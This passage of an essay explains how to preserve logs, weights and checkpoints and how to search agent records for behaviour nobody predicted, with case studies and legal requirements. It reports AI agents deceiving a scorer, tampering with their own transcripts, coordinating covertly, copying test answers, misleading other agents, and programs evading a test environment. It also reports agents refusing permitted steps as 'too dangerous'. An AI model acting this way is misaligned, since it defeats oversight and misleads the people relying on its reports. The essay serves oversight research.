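Engineers can prevent this by making the computer add numbers in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines did so, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order increased the time from 26 seconds to 42, so companies are unlikely to use it for every customer. They could use it for experiments with groups of agents, where they have most reason to expect surprises, but they would have to turn it on before the episode began.

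A perfect replay would only confirm that the investigators had saved everything relevant. To learn why something happened, they need to restart from a copy of the whole system saved shortly before the behaviour began, and vary the conditions. One rerun would not be enough, because the same request can lead to different actions. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically.

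Saved text is more useful for looking inside a model. If investigators have the weights and the exact text of a run, they can feed that text back through the model and recalculate its activations almost exactly. The model doesn't choose any tokens when they do this, so random sampling doesn't affect the result.

### Keeping the weights

All of this depends on someone still having the model. Companies regularly withdraw old models, and a researcher who has studied one through a company's service can then no longer experiment on it. Outsiders can keep copies of openly released models but not of most leading ones.

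In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of those it used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This promise is valuable, but it doesn't cover every checkpoint from training, which researchers would need to find out when a behaviour first appeared. It also gives outsiders no right to use the preserved models and makes no provision for the company closing.

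The cost of storage is a weak reason for deleting weights. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Protecting the copy from thieves costs more, as does maintaining software and hardware that can still run it. Developers should keep the harness and the numerical software with the weights, because a checkpoint in a different harness may not show the behaviour.

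Companies could delete most training checkpoints after a fixed time if they kept a regular series, such as one per week of training. When an episode occurs, they should suspend deletion of every model involved and the checkpoints leading up to it.

### Ruling out ordinary explanations

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to the company, someone had modified Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Ezell and colleagues use this case to show how a system prompt can encourage bad behaviour. It is also a good reason to save the prompt with every log, because a reader who had only the conversations might have wondered whether the model had developed a fixation.

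A change in training can be just as misleading. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then flattered users excessively. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each beneficial when assessed alone, had combined to cause this. To check for such combined effects, investigators need a dated list of every change to the model's data, training methods and harness. They also need to be able to search the training data, since a strange phrase may come from a text the model has memorised.

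The chain of thought can also help, but developers of agents may never receive the full text. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw stores whatever the model's provider sends, and that providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send only summaries of the reasoning. A summary is likely to describe something unfamiliar in familiar terms. Only the provider could keep the full text, so it should do so for any flagged run.

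An agent's tools may explain some of its behaviour. A page it read may have contained hidden instructions, or a program may have returned an error that led it to try another approach. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record a tool's version, how the agent got access to it, and its state before, during and after use. They also suggest archiving the tool's documentation, because the online version may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

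### How common is it?

Nobody can tell from one striking transcript how often the behaviour in it occurs, so developers need to count all the runs in which it could have appeared and keep a random sample of them in full. If they keep only the runs that someone found interesting, interesting behaviour will seem more common than it is.

They should also record every failure to reproduce an episode, with the number of attempts. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion p of runs, the chance of not seeing it in n independent reruns is (1 − p)ⁿ. In the Feynman test, "New York City" appeared at the 103rd token in 0.8% of runs, so someone who repeated the request 100 times would have had about a 45% chance of never seeing it. Someone who never saw it might have concluded that the original report was wrong.

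As a rough rule, if a behaviour doesn't appear in n reruns, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. Thirty failed reruns are compatible with a rate of up to about 10%, and it takes 3,000 to lower that limit to one in a thousand. A note of "could not reproduce" is therefore nearly useless without the number of attempts.

### Lessons from other rare events

Scientists who study wild animals often can't recreate what they see. In the 1980s the psychologist Richard Byrne watched a young baboon called Paul approach an adult female who had just dug up some food. Paul looked around and screamed. His mother ran over and chased the other female away, and Paul ate the food. It looked like deception, but Paul might only have learned that screaming near an adult with food often got him some.

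Byrne and his colleague Andrew Whiten asked other primatologists for similar observations, and by 1990 they had collected 253. They defined tactical deception as an animal using a normal act in a way that is likely to mislead another animal and benefit the deceiver. Observers could therefore contribute a case without claiming to know what the animal intended. Byrne and Whiten judged the evidence for intention separately.

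Critics objected that many anecdotes are still only anecdotes, but the collection allowed a test that no single story could have supported. In 2004 Byrne and Nadia Corp found more reports of deception in species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, after adjusting for how much researchers had studied each species. Without that adjustment, the most closely watched species would have seemed the most deceptive. Similarly, the most widely used AI models would seem the strangest if reports weren't adjusted for how much each model is used.

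Medicine has longer experience of publishing single cases. On 5 June 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control published the first report of what became known as AIDS, describing five young men in Los Angeles with a rare form of pneumonia. The report gave the patients' histories and test results first, then suggested in a separate editorial note that the men had a fault in the immune system, perhaps from a common exposure. If that suggestion had been wrong, doctors could still have used the case descriptions.

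The CARE guidelines of 2013 set out good practice for medical case reports in a checklist of 13 items. These include a timeline, the diagnoses the doctors considered, any unexpected events and the outcome. Recording which explanations were considered and rejected would be particularly useful in AI, because later readers could see which ones nobody thought of.

The closest precedent comes from digital evolution, in which programs copy themselves with random changes and compete. To keep his programs from evolving to reproduce faster, Charles Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced too quickly there. After a while, reproduction in the main population sped up again. The programs had evolved not to reproduce when they received the test environment's inputs, so they survived the test and reproduced quickly outside it.

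Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues published this story and others like it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They explain that researchers had usually treated such surprises as faults to fix, and that the stories had mostly spread by word of mouth. Collecting first-hand accounts was worthwhile, but many were years old by then, and a collection of memorable stories can't show how often surprises occur. AI companies could add a category for unexplained behaviour to their existing systems for reporting software faults, and require staff to save the logs before fixing the problem.

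All three fields suggest keeping observation apart from interpretation. Someone should write down what happened on the same day, with extracts from the log, because people tend to remember odd details as more ordinary than they were. Nobody should edit this record afterwards. People can add interpretations later, each with a name and date, but should not replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues describe a program called Watson that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Its results may be useful, but they too belong with the interpretations because the agent never wrote them.

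### An invented example

The following episode and all its numbers are invented. Two agents are looking for duplicate entries in a library catalogue when they begin exchanging signs that nobody taught them.

| Part of the record | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Observation | Between 10:14 and 11:40, agents A and B exchanged 88 messages. Of these, 61 contained one or more of the signs q1, q2, q3, q4 and q7. One message read "q1 q3 4417 5120". All 88 are attached. |
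| Observer | An engineer who was looking into a delay at 11:25. She expected plain English. She wrote the observation at 11:50. |
| Order of events | A used q1 at 10:14:08. B read the message at 10:14:11 and used q1 at 10:14:30. B introduced q7 at 10:52. The message counters agree with the clocks. |
| System | Both agents ran on the same checkpoint at temperature 1. The team had installed version 58 of the harness the day before. It limits messages to 200 characters, and version 57 had no limit. |
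| Saved material | The full text of every model call, the seeds, all tool replies, a copy of the catalogue, the harness, and restart points from 10:10 and 10:50. The company has suspended deletion of the checkpoint. |
| Outside influence | Nobody wrote to the agents after 09:30, and they had no web access. The signs do not appear in the instructions or the catalogue. Nobody has searched the training data. |
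| Reruns, added over two days | From the beginning, signs appeared in 9 of 40 runs with the limit and 0 of 40 without it. The sign q7 appeared in none of these. From the 10:50 restart point, q7 appeared in 2 of 40. |
| Earlier runs | No signs in a random sample of 500 runs with version 57. |
| Interpretation by the engineer, same day | The agents were abbreviating to fit the limit. "Same author", "same edition", "check again" and "finished" fit every use of q1 to q4. |
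| Interpretation by a colleague, next day | Agrees about q1 to q4. B attached q7 to 23 catalogue entries, and neither of us can see what they have in common. It may be an error. |
| Unsuccessful tests | Deleting q7 from the messages made no measurable difference in 20 reruns. Three people who studied the 23 entries could not predict which others B would mark. |
| Status | q1 to q4 explained. q7 unexplained. Review in one year. |

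The harness version is the most informative detail. Without it, people might have announced that two agents had invented a private language for reasons of their own. If the limit made no difference, a split as uneven as 9 to 0 would occur well under 1% of the time, so the limit is probably part of the cause. The signs are still interesting, but much less mysterious as a sensible response to a restriction.

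The remaining sign, q7, is probably a mistake. It stays at level 1 on the scale adapted from astrobiology, because nobody has ruled out a source in the training data. But suppose the library discovered a year later that 20 of the 23 entries had the wrong publication date. An investigator could then give the saved checkpoint new entries with wrong dates and see whether it marked them too. If the engineer had recorded only that the agents used abbreviations, nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

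### Who should keep the records?

Text takes little space to store. A token takes about four bytes, so a transcript of three million tokens takes about 12 megabytes, and 1,300 such transcripts would fit on a small memory stick. Activations take far more space. For a hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer, they would take two megabytes per token, or six terabytes for the same transcript. Developers should normally save the text and weights and recalculate the activations when somebody needs them. Staff time is probably the largest cost, which is another reason to keep the first report short.

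Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping everything. A personal assistant's logs can contain its owner's emails, contacts and habits. OpenClaw stores some login credentials in its main settings file, so anyone who archived its whole folder would copy those too.

Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. They recommend a similar policy for agents, with complete logs kept for a standard period and for longer if an investigation needs them or the agent does risky work. Some business customers have agreements under which the company stores nothing, so the developer would have no record of episodes in their systems.

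Thirty days would often be too short a time to keep transcripts. Outside researchers found the agents' pages on the German wiki about three months after the first posts. By then, a developer that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have lost the earliest ones. Those agents were doing a company's own training or test tasks, so their transcripts probably contained few customer secrets. Developers could keep transcripts of internal runs for a year or more without raising most of the privacy problems that customers' conversations do.

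When developers share logs, they can replace each name with the same label throughout so that readers can still follow who did what. Programs that automatically remove passwords may also remove an unfamiliar notation, because they look for strings of characters that don't resemble ordinary words. Developers should therefore keep a protected copy of the original logs and let investigators check what the program removed.

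Logs also need protection from the agents they record. In July, agents altered parts of some transcripts. Most logging methods that Wang and colleagues reviewed run inside the agent's own software, where they can capture the most detail. Others record from outside, for example by watching network traffic or the operating system. Outside records capture less about what an action meant, but an agent is less likely to be able to alter them. Using both is best because differences between them may reveal tampering.

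People may want to alter records too. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash. If the hash of each log entry also covers the hash before it, nobody can alter or remove an earlier entry without changing every later hash. A company could send the latest hash to an outside organisation every day without revealing anything in the log. This would show whether anyone had later changed the entries recorded up to that day, but not whether the log was complete or accurate in the first place.

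Only the developer can practically keep the weights and full logs, because they contain trade secrets and could help attackers. But it shouldn't decide alone what to delete, because developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings, as Ezell and colleagues point out. An outside archive, run by a public institute or a non-profit, could hold the daily hashes and a copy of each short report, and could order a company to suspend deletion while someone investigates. Such an order should expire after a year unless the archive renews it, so that companies don't have to keep records of every puzzling episode indefinitely.

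### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules on logs. Article 12 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These rules are not yet in force because a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

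Since August 2025 the Act has also required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, and an episode may well begin during that period.

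California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

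- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

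Only the last can apply when nobody has come to harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to produce deception. The July agents tried to deceive what they took to be OpenAI's scorer during a test designed to produce hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion didn't apply, but would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to log what their models do. An incident report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. Developers must keep any information they redact from the safety documents they publish for five years, but this rule doesn't cover ordinary logs. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although the state will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. An analysis for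 the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, shorter than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which predates the final amendments, says developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. As in California, the reports will be exempt from public disclosure. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives 2028 as the year of the state's first annual summary.

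The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering unexpected behaviour. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The amended text on the New York State Senate's website replaces that version. The governor signed the amendments in March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they bring the law into line with California's. New York's definition of an incident is now largely the same as California's, so it also leaves out most behaviour that harms nobody.

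The catalogue agents in the invented example harmed and deceived nobody. None of the three laws would have required the company to report them or to keep the checkpoint that might one day explain q7.

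## How can records be searched for behaviour nobody predicted?

Searching a log requires some description of the target, and a new behaviour has none yet. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found most of the relevant transcripts only by searching for the location of the agents' message board, which people knew about by then.

### Four kinds of search

A keyword search needs the most exact description of what to look for. It takes little enough computing power to run on every log, and it works well for finding more of something people have already seen. In the invented library example, a search for "q7" would find every use of that sign in seconds, but nobody would have thought to type it before the engineer noticed the signs.

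A person or a language model can read each transcript and decide which labels from a fixed list apply. The reader can recognise a refusal however the agent phrases it. But a reader limited to the list will tend to put strange behaviour under the nearest label, much as the moderator of the German wiki apparently took the agents' pages for spam. Such a reader might have labelled the library agents' signs a formatting error.

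Clustering sorts records into groups without needing labels in advance. A program turns each transcript, or a summary of it, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups the similar texts, and people examine and name the groups. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, does this with summaries of conversations. It revealed a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam, although the individual conversations looked harmless. An unplanned group of agents might show up in the same way. However, transcripts about the same subject tend to be grouped together whatever the agents did, and a summary leaves out anything that seemed unimportant to whoever wrote it. A behaviour that occurs only once or twice doesn't form a group. Clio also discards very small groups to protect users' privacy, which would remove the rarest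 behaviour.

Someone can also read transcripts and look for anything odd. This is the best way to catch an event that happened only once, but the results depend heavily on the reader. People read slowly and bring expectations. AI models are faster, but those METR and Redwood relied on tended to side with the agents they were reading about. Models also learn what is normal largely from human writing, so they might flag an odd phrase more readily than an odd pattern of actions.

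### How much reading would it take?

The calculation is the same as for reruns that fail to reproduce a behaviour. For someone who reads transcripts at random, it gives these results:

| How common the behaviour is | Chance of meeting it in 300 transcripts | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

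The AI analysis of the July transcripts cost about $300 per transcript. At that price, analysing 30,000 would cost about $9 million, although the July transcripts were unusually long and the analysts searched them many times.

The figures in the table also apply only if the reader recognises the behaviour every time. A reader who notices it only half the time would need about 60,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of spotting a behaviour that appears in one transcript in 10,000.

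Choosing which transcripts to read can greatly reduce the work. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, of which 100 show the behaviour, and its staff read only from the 10,000 longest. If half of the 100 cases are among those, the rate rises to 1 in 200, and reading about 600 transcripts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. But if the behaviour has nothing to do with length, the 10,000 will contain about one case, and the staff will have gained nothing by selecting them. If the behaviour makes transcripts shorter, they may never find it. They should therefore also read some transcripts drawn at random from the whole million.

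A reader who picks one agent's transcript at random should also look at the transcripts of agents that exchanged messages or files with that agent, to have a chance of finding a group like the one in the naming game.

### From a surprising score to a scanner

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a procedure based on current practice. Many of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They advise researchers to

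1. define the purpose of the analysis
2. organise the logs in a database
3. explore them
4. narrow the question to particular signals
5. build a scanner
6. validate the scanner
7. use the results.

A scanner is any automatic method of finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with a list of instructions.

In one example, agents attempted 40 cybersecurity challenges ten times each and did worse than expected. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents declining important steps, often because these were "too dangerous". A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such cases, but further reading turned up clear refusals that contained none of the obvious words. The researchers then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

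They checked this scanner on 400 samples labelled by a researcher and report that it chose the right category 99.0% of the time. (They name GPT-5 as the model they were validating but give the score for Claude Sonnet 4.) During the check, they also found agents that gave up after claiming a challenge was impossible, so they widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include this behaviour.

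A scanner's 99% accuracy on refusals is weak evidence of how well it would detect something new, because people have known for years that models refuse requests, and refusals are fairly easy to label. The researchers found the problem before they had a scanner, because a low score surprised them and they read the transcripts behind it.

The exploration step is therefore the most useful one here. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and runs by models that solved hard tasks while failing easier ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect a strange intelligence to show this second pattern. For a scanner with fixed categories, Dubois and colleagues recommend adding an "other" category, with an explanation, and comparing several models' answers to find where they disagree. They also suggest checking a sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not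 flag, since otherwise nobody would learn what it missed.

They removed incomplete runs from their database, a routine step that is sensible for measuring how often agents refuse but could hide an episode. The main coordinators of the July attack stopped before they had finished, so a similar filter might have removed their transcripts.

### How reliable are AI readers?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that testers have to examine logs because they cannot anticipate everything agents will do. The researchers began with hundreds of public logs, grouped the anomalies they found, and compared the groups with problems that other organisations had reported. In one case, agents that were supposed to research questions on the web had found the test's answers online and copied them, which their scores did not reveal.

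Their procedure has four parts. Researchers should decide what the analysis is meant to establish and make sure the logs contain all the data needed to do so. They should compare automatic labels with human judgements, preferably on transcripts they did not use to develop the labels. Finally, they should measure how the labels relate to success and failure, without claiming that one causes the other unless they have done an experiment.

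Kirgis and colleagues tried this on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer. They looked for tasks that agents almost never completed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. The second pattern is strange whatever its cause, so they could search for it without knowing what they would find. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In some, the answer key conflicted with the airline's stated policy. The faulty tasks had made the agents look much less reliable than they were, and leaving them out raised the average chance that an agent would succeed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%.

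The researchers also had two AI models judge all 50 tasks. They later discovered that a team at Amazon had already examined the same test.

| Who judged the tasks | Tasks flagged as faulty | Also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | Not flagged by them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |

The models found nearly all the faults that the researchers had found, but raised many more apparent false alarms than the Amazon team. Some of these alarms may have pointed to real faults, since human labels can be wrong and the two human teams disagreed about nine tasks.

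Agreement between the models was not much of a safeguard. Both flagged the same 29 tasks, but the researchers considered at least six of them sound. Tests can fail for the same reason, and using a second model from another company evidently did not prevent this.

Sonnet 4.5 flagged 9 of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered sound, or 36%. At that rate, a search of 10,000 transcripts for a single case would flag about 3,600 ordinary ones. Without a much better scanner, someone would have to read those too.

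Critics object that AI readers create the same difficulties for testers as the agents whose records they read. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is a good reply when the behaviour is known. A model asked to report anything unusual has a harder job, because it has to decide what counts as unusual, and researchers have no set of correct answers to check its decisions against.

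### An "AI Anthropologist"

Simulated worlds are convenient for testing such methods because researchers can record everything and run the same world again. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world in which 20 agents start out on a grid, look for food, reproduce, and die after at most 100 turns. Agents can leave written notes that outlast them. The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, ending each run after 3,000 turns or when the population died out, whichever came first.

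This produced too much text for people to read, so the researchers used Claude models, which they call the AI Anthropologist, to read it. For each agent, a model read the log and tagged events, such as a deception, and longer behaviours, such as foraging. It had to support each tag with an exact quotation from the log and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. A further pass then checked the tags against the log and corrected or rejected them.

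Exact quotations are a good safeguard, because a simple program can check that the words occur and a person can go straight to the passage. In one run, an agent left a note warning that food was scarce in the south. The note alone could have been an honest mistake, but the agent had written in its reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others and keep a clear path for itself.

The annotator could also use the tag "Unexpected", with a description in its own words, for behaviour that fitted no other tag. But the published instructions require quotations and confidence scores only for events and behaviours. "Unexpected" belongs to a separate group of tags that need only a short comment, and the second pass does not check them. The least familiar findings therefore had the weakest evidence. The second pass also had instructions not to annotate the log from scratch, so it could remove false alarms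 but was unlikely to find missed cases.

*TerraLingua* mentions a comparison between the annotator's analyses and human assessments, but doesn't report how often they agreed. One experiment provides a partial check. The annotator had to identify which notes built on earlier ones, and in the main version of the world the longest chain of such notes averaged 175 steps. In another version, agents could write notes but couldn't see existing ones, so the chains should have been very short, but the longest still averaged 51. Some of those links may be real, because agents could still remember things and talk to one another. Others may be false alarms, caused by agents writing similar notes independently.

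The researchers also looked for groups without deciding beforehand what the groups would do. They counted contacts between agents, giving more weight to an exchange of notes than to a conversation, and used a program to find communities of closely connected agents. On average, about 41% of the agents in a note's own community read it, compared with 6% of those outside. The researchers chose the weights, and different ones might have produced different communities. But a method like this could point investigators to a group before anyone had read its messages.

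### Watching first, labelling afterwards

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put AI coding assistants in control of a simulated body on an island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored but gave it no task. Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours there. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept their written memories. They built towers, climbed hills, drew patterns with the cubes, tested how objects fell and invented versions of bowling and basketball.

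The researchers borrowed their method from the study of animal behaviour. They watched replays, listed recurring activities, and had a language model label the transcripts from that list. Watching first made the list less dependent on what they had expected to see. But they acknowledge that a fixed list limits how much variety they can measure, and a rare activity that nobody watched would have no label.

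Labels can also add an interpretation. When an agent did nothing and answered each prompt to continue with a single full stop, the researchers labelled this "resting", because agents often described such moments as a break. The label "no action" would have recorded the same behaviour without suggesting that the agent was tired. The researchers leave open whether the agents experienced anything like fun.

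Some of their evidence doesn't depend on labels. Eight agents recorded in their memory files that they had climbed the island's highest point, and the record of their positions confirms it. After the 30 hours, the researchers set tasks such as building a tall tower, and agents with experience of the island generally did better than new ones. Deleting an agent's notes about a technique made the agent worse at the task that required it, while deleting a false belief improved performance. The notes therefore contained knowledge the agents could use. Some agents discovered an effective technique that the simulator's designers did not know was possible. This is a modest but clear example of emergent behaviour, and people could understand it once they saw it.

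The differences between the agents show that a single run can be misleading. All thirteen started in the same conditions, but agent 12 never got onto a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures out of cubes. Someone who had run only that agent might have concluded that the model doesn't climb. Cloos and colleagues could see that agent 12 was unusual because they had run twelve others.

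A single run can establish that a behaviour is possible, but comparing models takes many more runs. If 30% of the simulated societies run on a certain model turn violent, then in 42% of pairs run on that model, one society will turn violent and the other will not (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If the two societies ran on different models, people could easily mistake a chance difference like this for a difference in the models' character.

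### Could a statistic raise the alarm?

Researchers have already detected one kind of unplanned behaviour without first describing what it would look like. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. They repeatedly joined two strings at random, ran the result as a program that could alter itself, and split it back into two strings. Very little happened at first, but in about 40% of runs, programs that copied themselves appeared within 16,000 rounds, although nobody had written one or rewarded copying.

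To detect this, the researchers used a statistic they called high-order entropy. It compares how varied the individual characters are with how far a compression program can shrink the whole text. These rough values are for very long texts made of As and Bs:

| Text | Bits per letter, judging only by how common each letter is | Bits per letter after compression | High-order entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
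| AAAAAAAA... | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As and Bs chosen by tossing a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ABABABAB... | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The statistic is low when the characters are all alike or random, and high when varied characters form a repeated pattern. Once a program began to fill the collection with copies of itself, the collection became much easier to compress and the statistic rose sharply. The researchers could then examine the programs to see how they worked. They did not need to know in advance what code a self-copying program would contain, though they were hoping to find something like copying.

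Finding one statistic that did the same for AI agents would be much harder. Random bytes start with no structure, so any lasting structure is new, but agents' messages are structured from the start by their training, instructions and tasks. *TerraLingua* measured the complexity of agents' notes using compression and three other properties of the text. Average complexity was highest in the version whose instructions encouraged creativity, and those populations died out after only about 108 turns. The score probably reflected the instructions more than any culture that had developed.

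Narrower statistics look more promising. Suppose a hundred agents in a naming game begin by choosing equally among ten names. The entropy of their choices, a measure of how unpredictable each choice is, starts at about 3.3 bits and falls to zero if they all settle on one name. A program could detect that a convention was forming without knowing which name would win. Entropy would also fall if somebody changed the instructions to recommend a name, so investigators would have to check for that and compare the result with agents that could not communicate. This method still requires someone to think of measuring names in the first place.

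Developers can also write down what they expect and have a program report exceptions. OpenAI meant the July agents to be isolated from one another, so an unusual string written by one agent should not have appeared later in text that another had read. A program could have searched for such strings even if nobody had predicted a message board. It would have raised some false alarms, because agents with similar tasks read the same documents and may write the same things, but it could have ignored any text that also appeared in the instructions or in shared files supplied by people.

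The same approach would have worked in the invented library. A program that listed every string that did not appear in the instructions, the catalogue or earlier runs would have reported q1, q2, q3 and q4 on the first morning, and q7 soon after the agents began to use it. It would also have listed misspellings, and somebody would still have had to read the list.
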